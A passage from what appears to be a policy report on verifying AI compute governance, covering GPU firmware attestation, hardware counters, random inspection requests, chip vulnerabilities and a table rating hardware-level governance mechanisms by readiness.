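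The hardware counter would detect VBIOS 5.1 only if its designers also made it check for a minimum version. The counter would need more than 32 bits, because at 1.5 billion cycles a second a 32-bit counter would return to zero after 2.9 seconds, and an attacker could try to restore its old value. A 64-bit counter would take about 390 years to return to zero.

Random requests prevent the administrator from working around a known schedule. If each of n requests comes at an independent random time during the day, the chance that at least one falls within the five hours is:

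p = 1 − (1 − 5/24)^n

This gives 21% for one request, 90% for 10 and 99% for 20. The short deadline stops the administrator from restoring the approved firmware before the GPU answers. But the method may not work at a site that has no outside connection for security reasons.

An electricity meter does not depend on the GPU's firmware. It could reveal an unexplained restart, and inspectors could then demand a new report, but it could not show which firmware had been running.

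### Doubts about the chips and the timetable

Baker and colleagues doubt that current AI chips could withstand attacks by a determined state. They cite an Intel report that counts 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 across Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. Firmware updates cannot fix some hardware flaws, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. These weaknesses are one reason for the other five layers, which include power sensors, devices that monitor network traffic, and protection for whistleblowers.

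Their criticism that NVIDIA's GPUs lack a region used only for security may be too harsh, because secure boot on the H100 begins in a dedicated security processor. That processor may still not be simple and isolated enough to satisfy the experts they interviewed.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware by how close they were to use. These ratings are the most relevant to firmware:

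| Mechanism | Rating in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection of data centres | Ready for use |
| Remote attestation and licensing based on existing commercial features | Near-term |
| The same, with resistance to a hostile state | Needs research and development |
| Proof of what a chip computed, from protected hardware | Needs research and development |
| Off switches in the hardware | Needs research and development |
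| Approval of each training run by several parties | Speculative |

Ansari also wrote that confidential computing on GPUs did not yet support multi-GPU jobs. That limit came from an older proposal and is probably out of date for a single server, since NVIDIA's confidential containers design now supports the eight-GPU B300 board. But a large training run uses hundreds or thousands of GPUs across many servers. Good reports from all eight GPUs in each server would not show that the network cards and switches connecting the servers were running approved firmware, or that the inspected state had declared every server in the run.

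Ansari argues that states should aim for hardware that reveals tampering, like the seals nuclear inspectors use, instead of hardware that nobody can tamper with. For firmware, this means that the hardware would not have to prevent undeclared changes as long as inspectors could reliably detect them.

Time may be a bigger obstacle. Ansari cites an estimate that chips that can securely measure their own use would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If the work had begun in April 2026, such chips would become widespread between October 2031 and April 2034.
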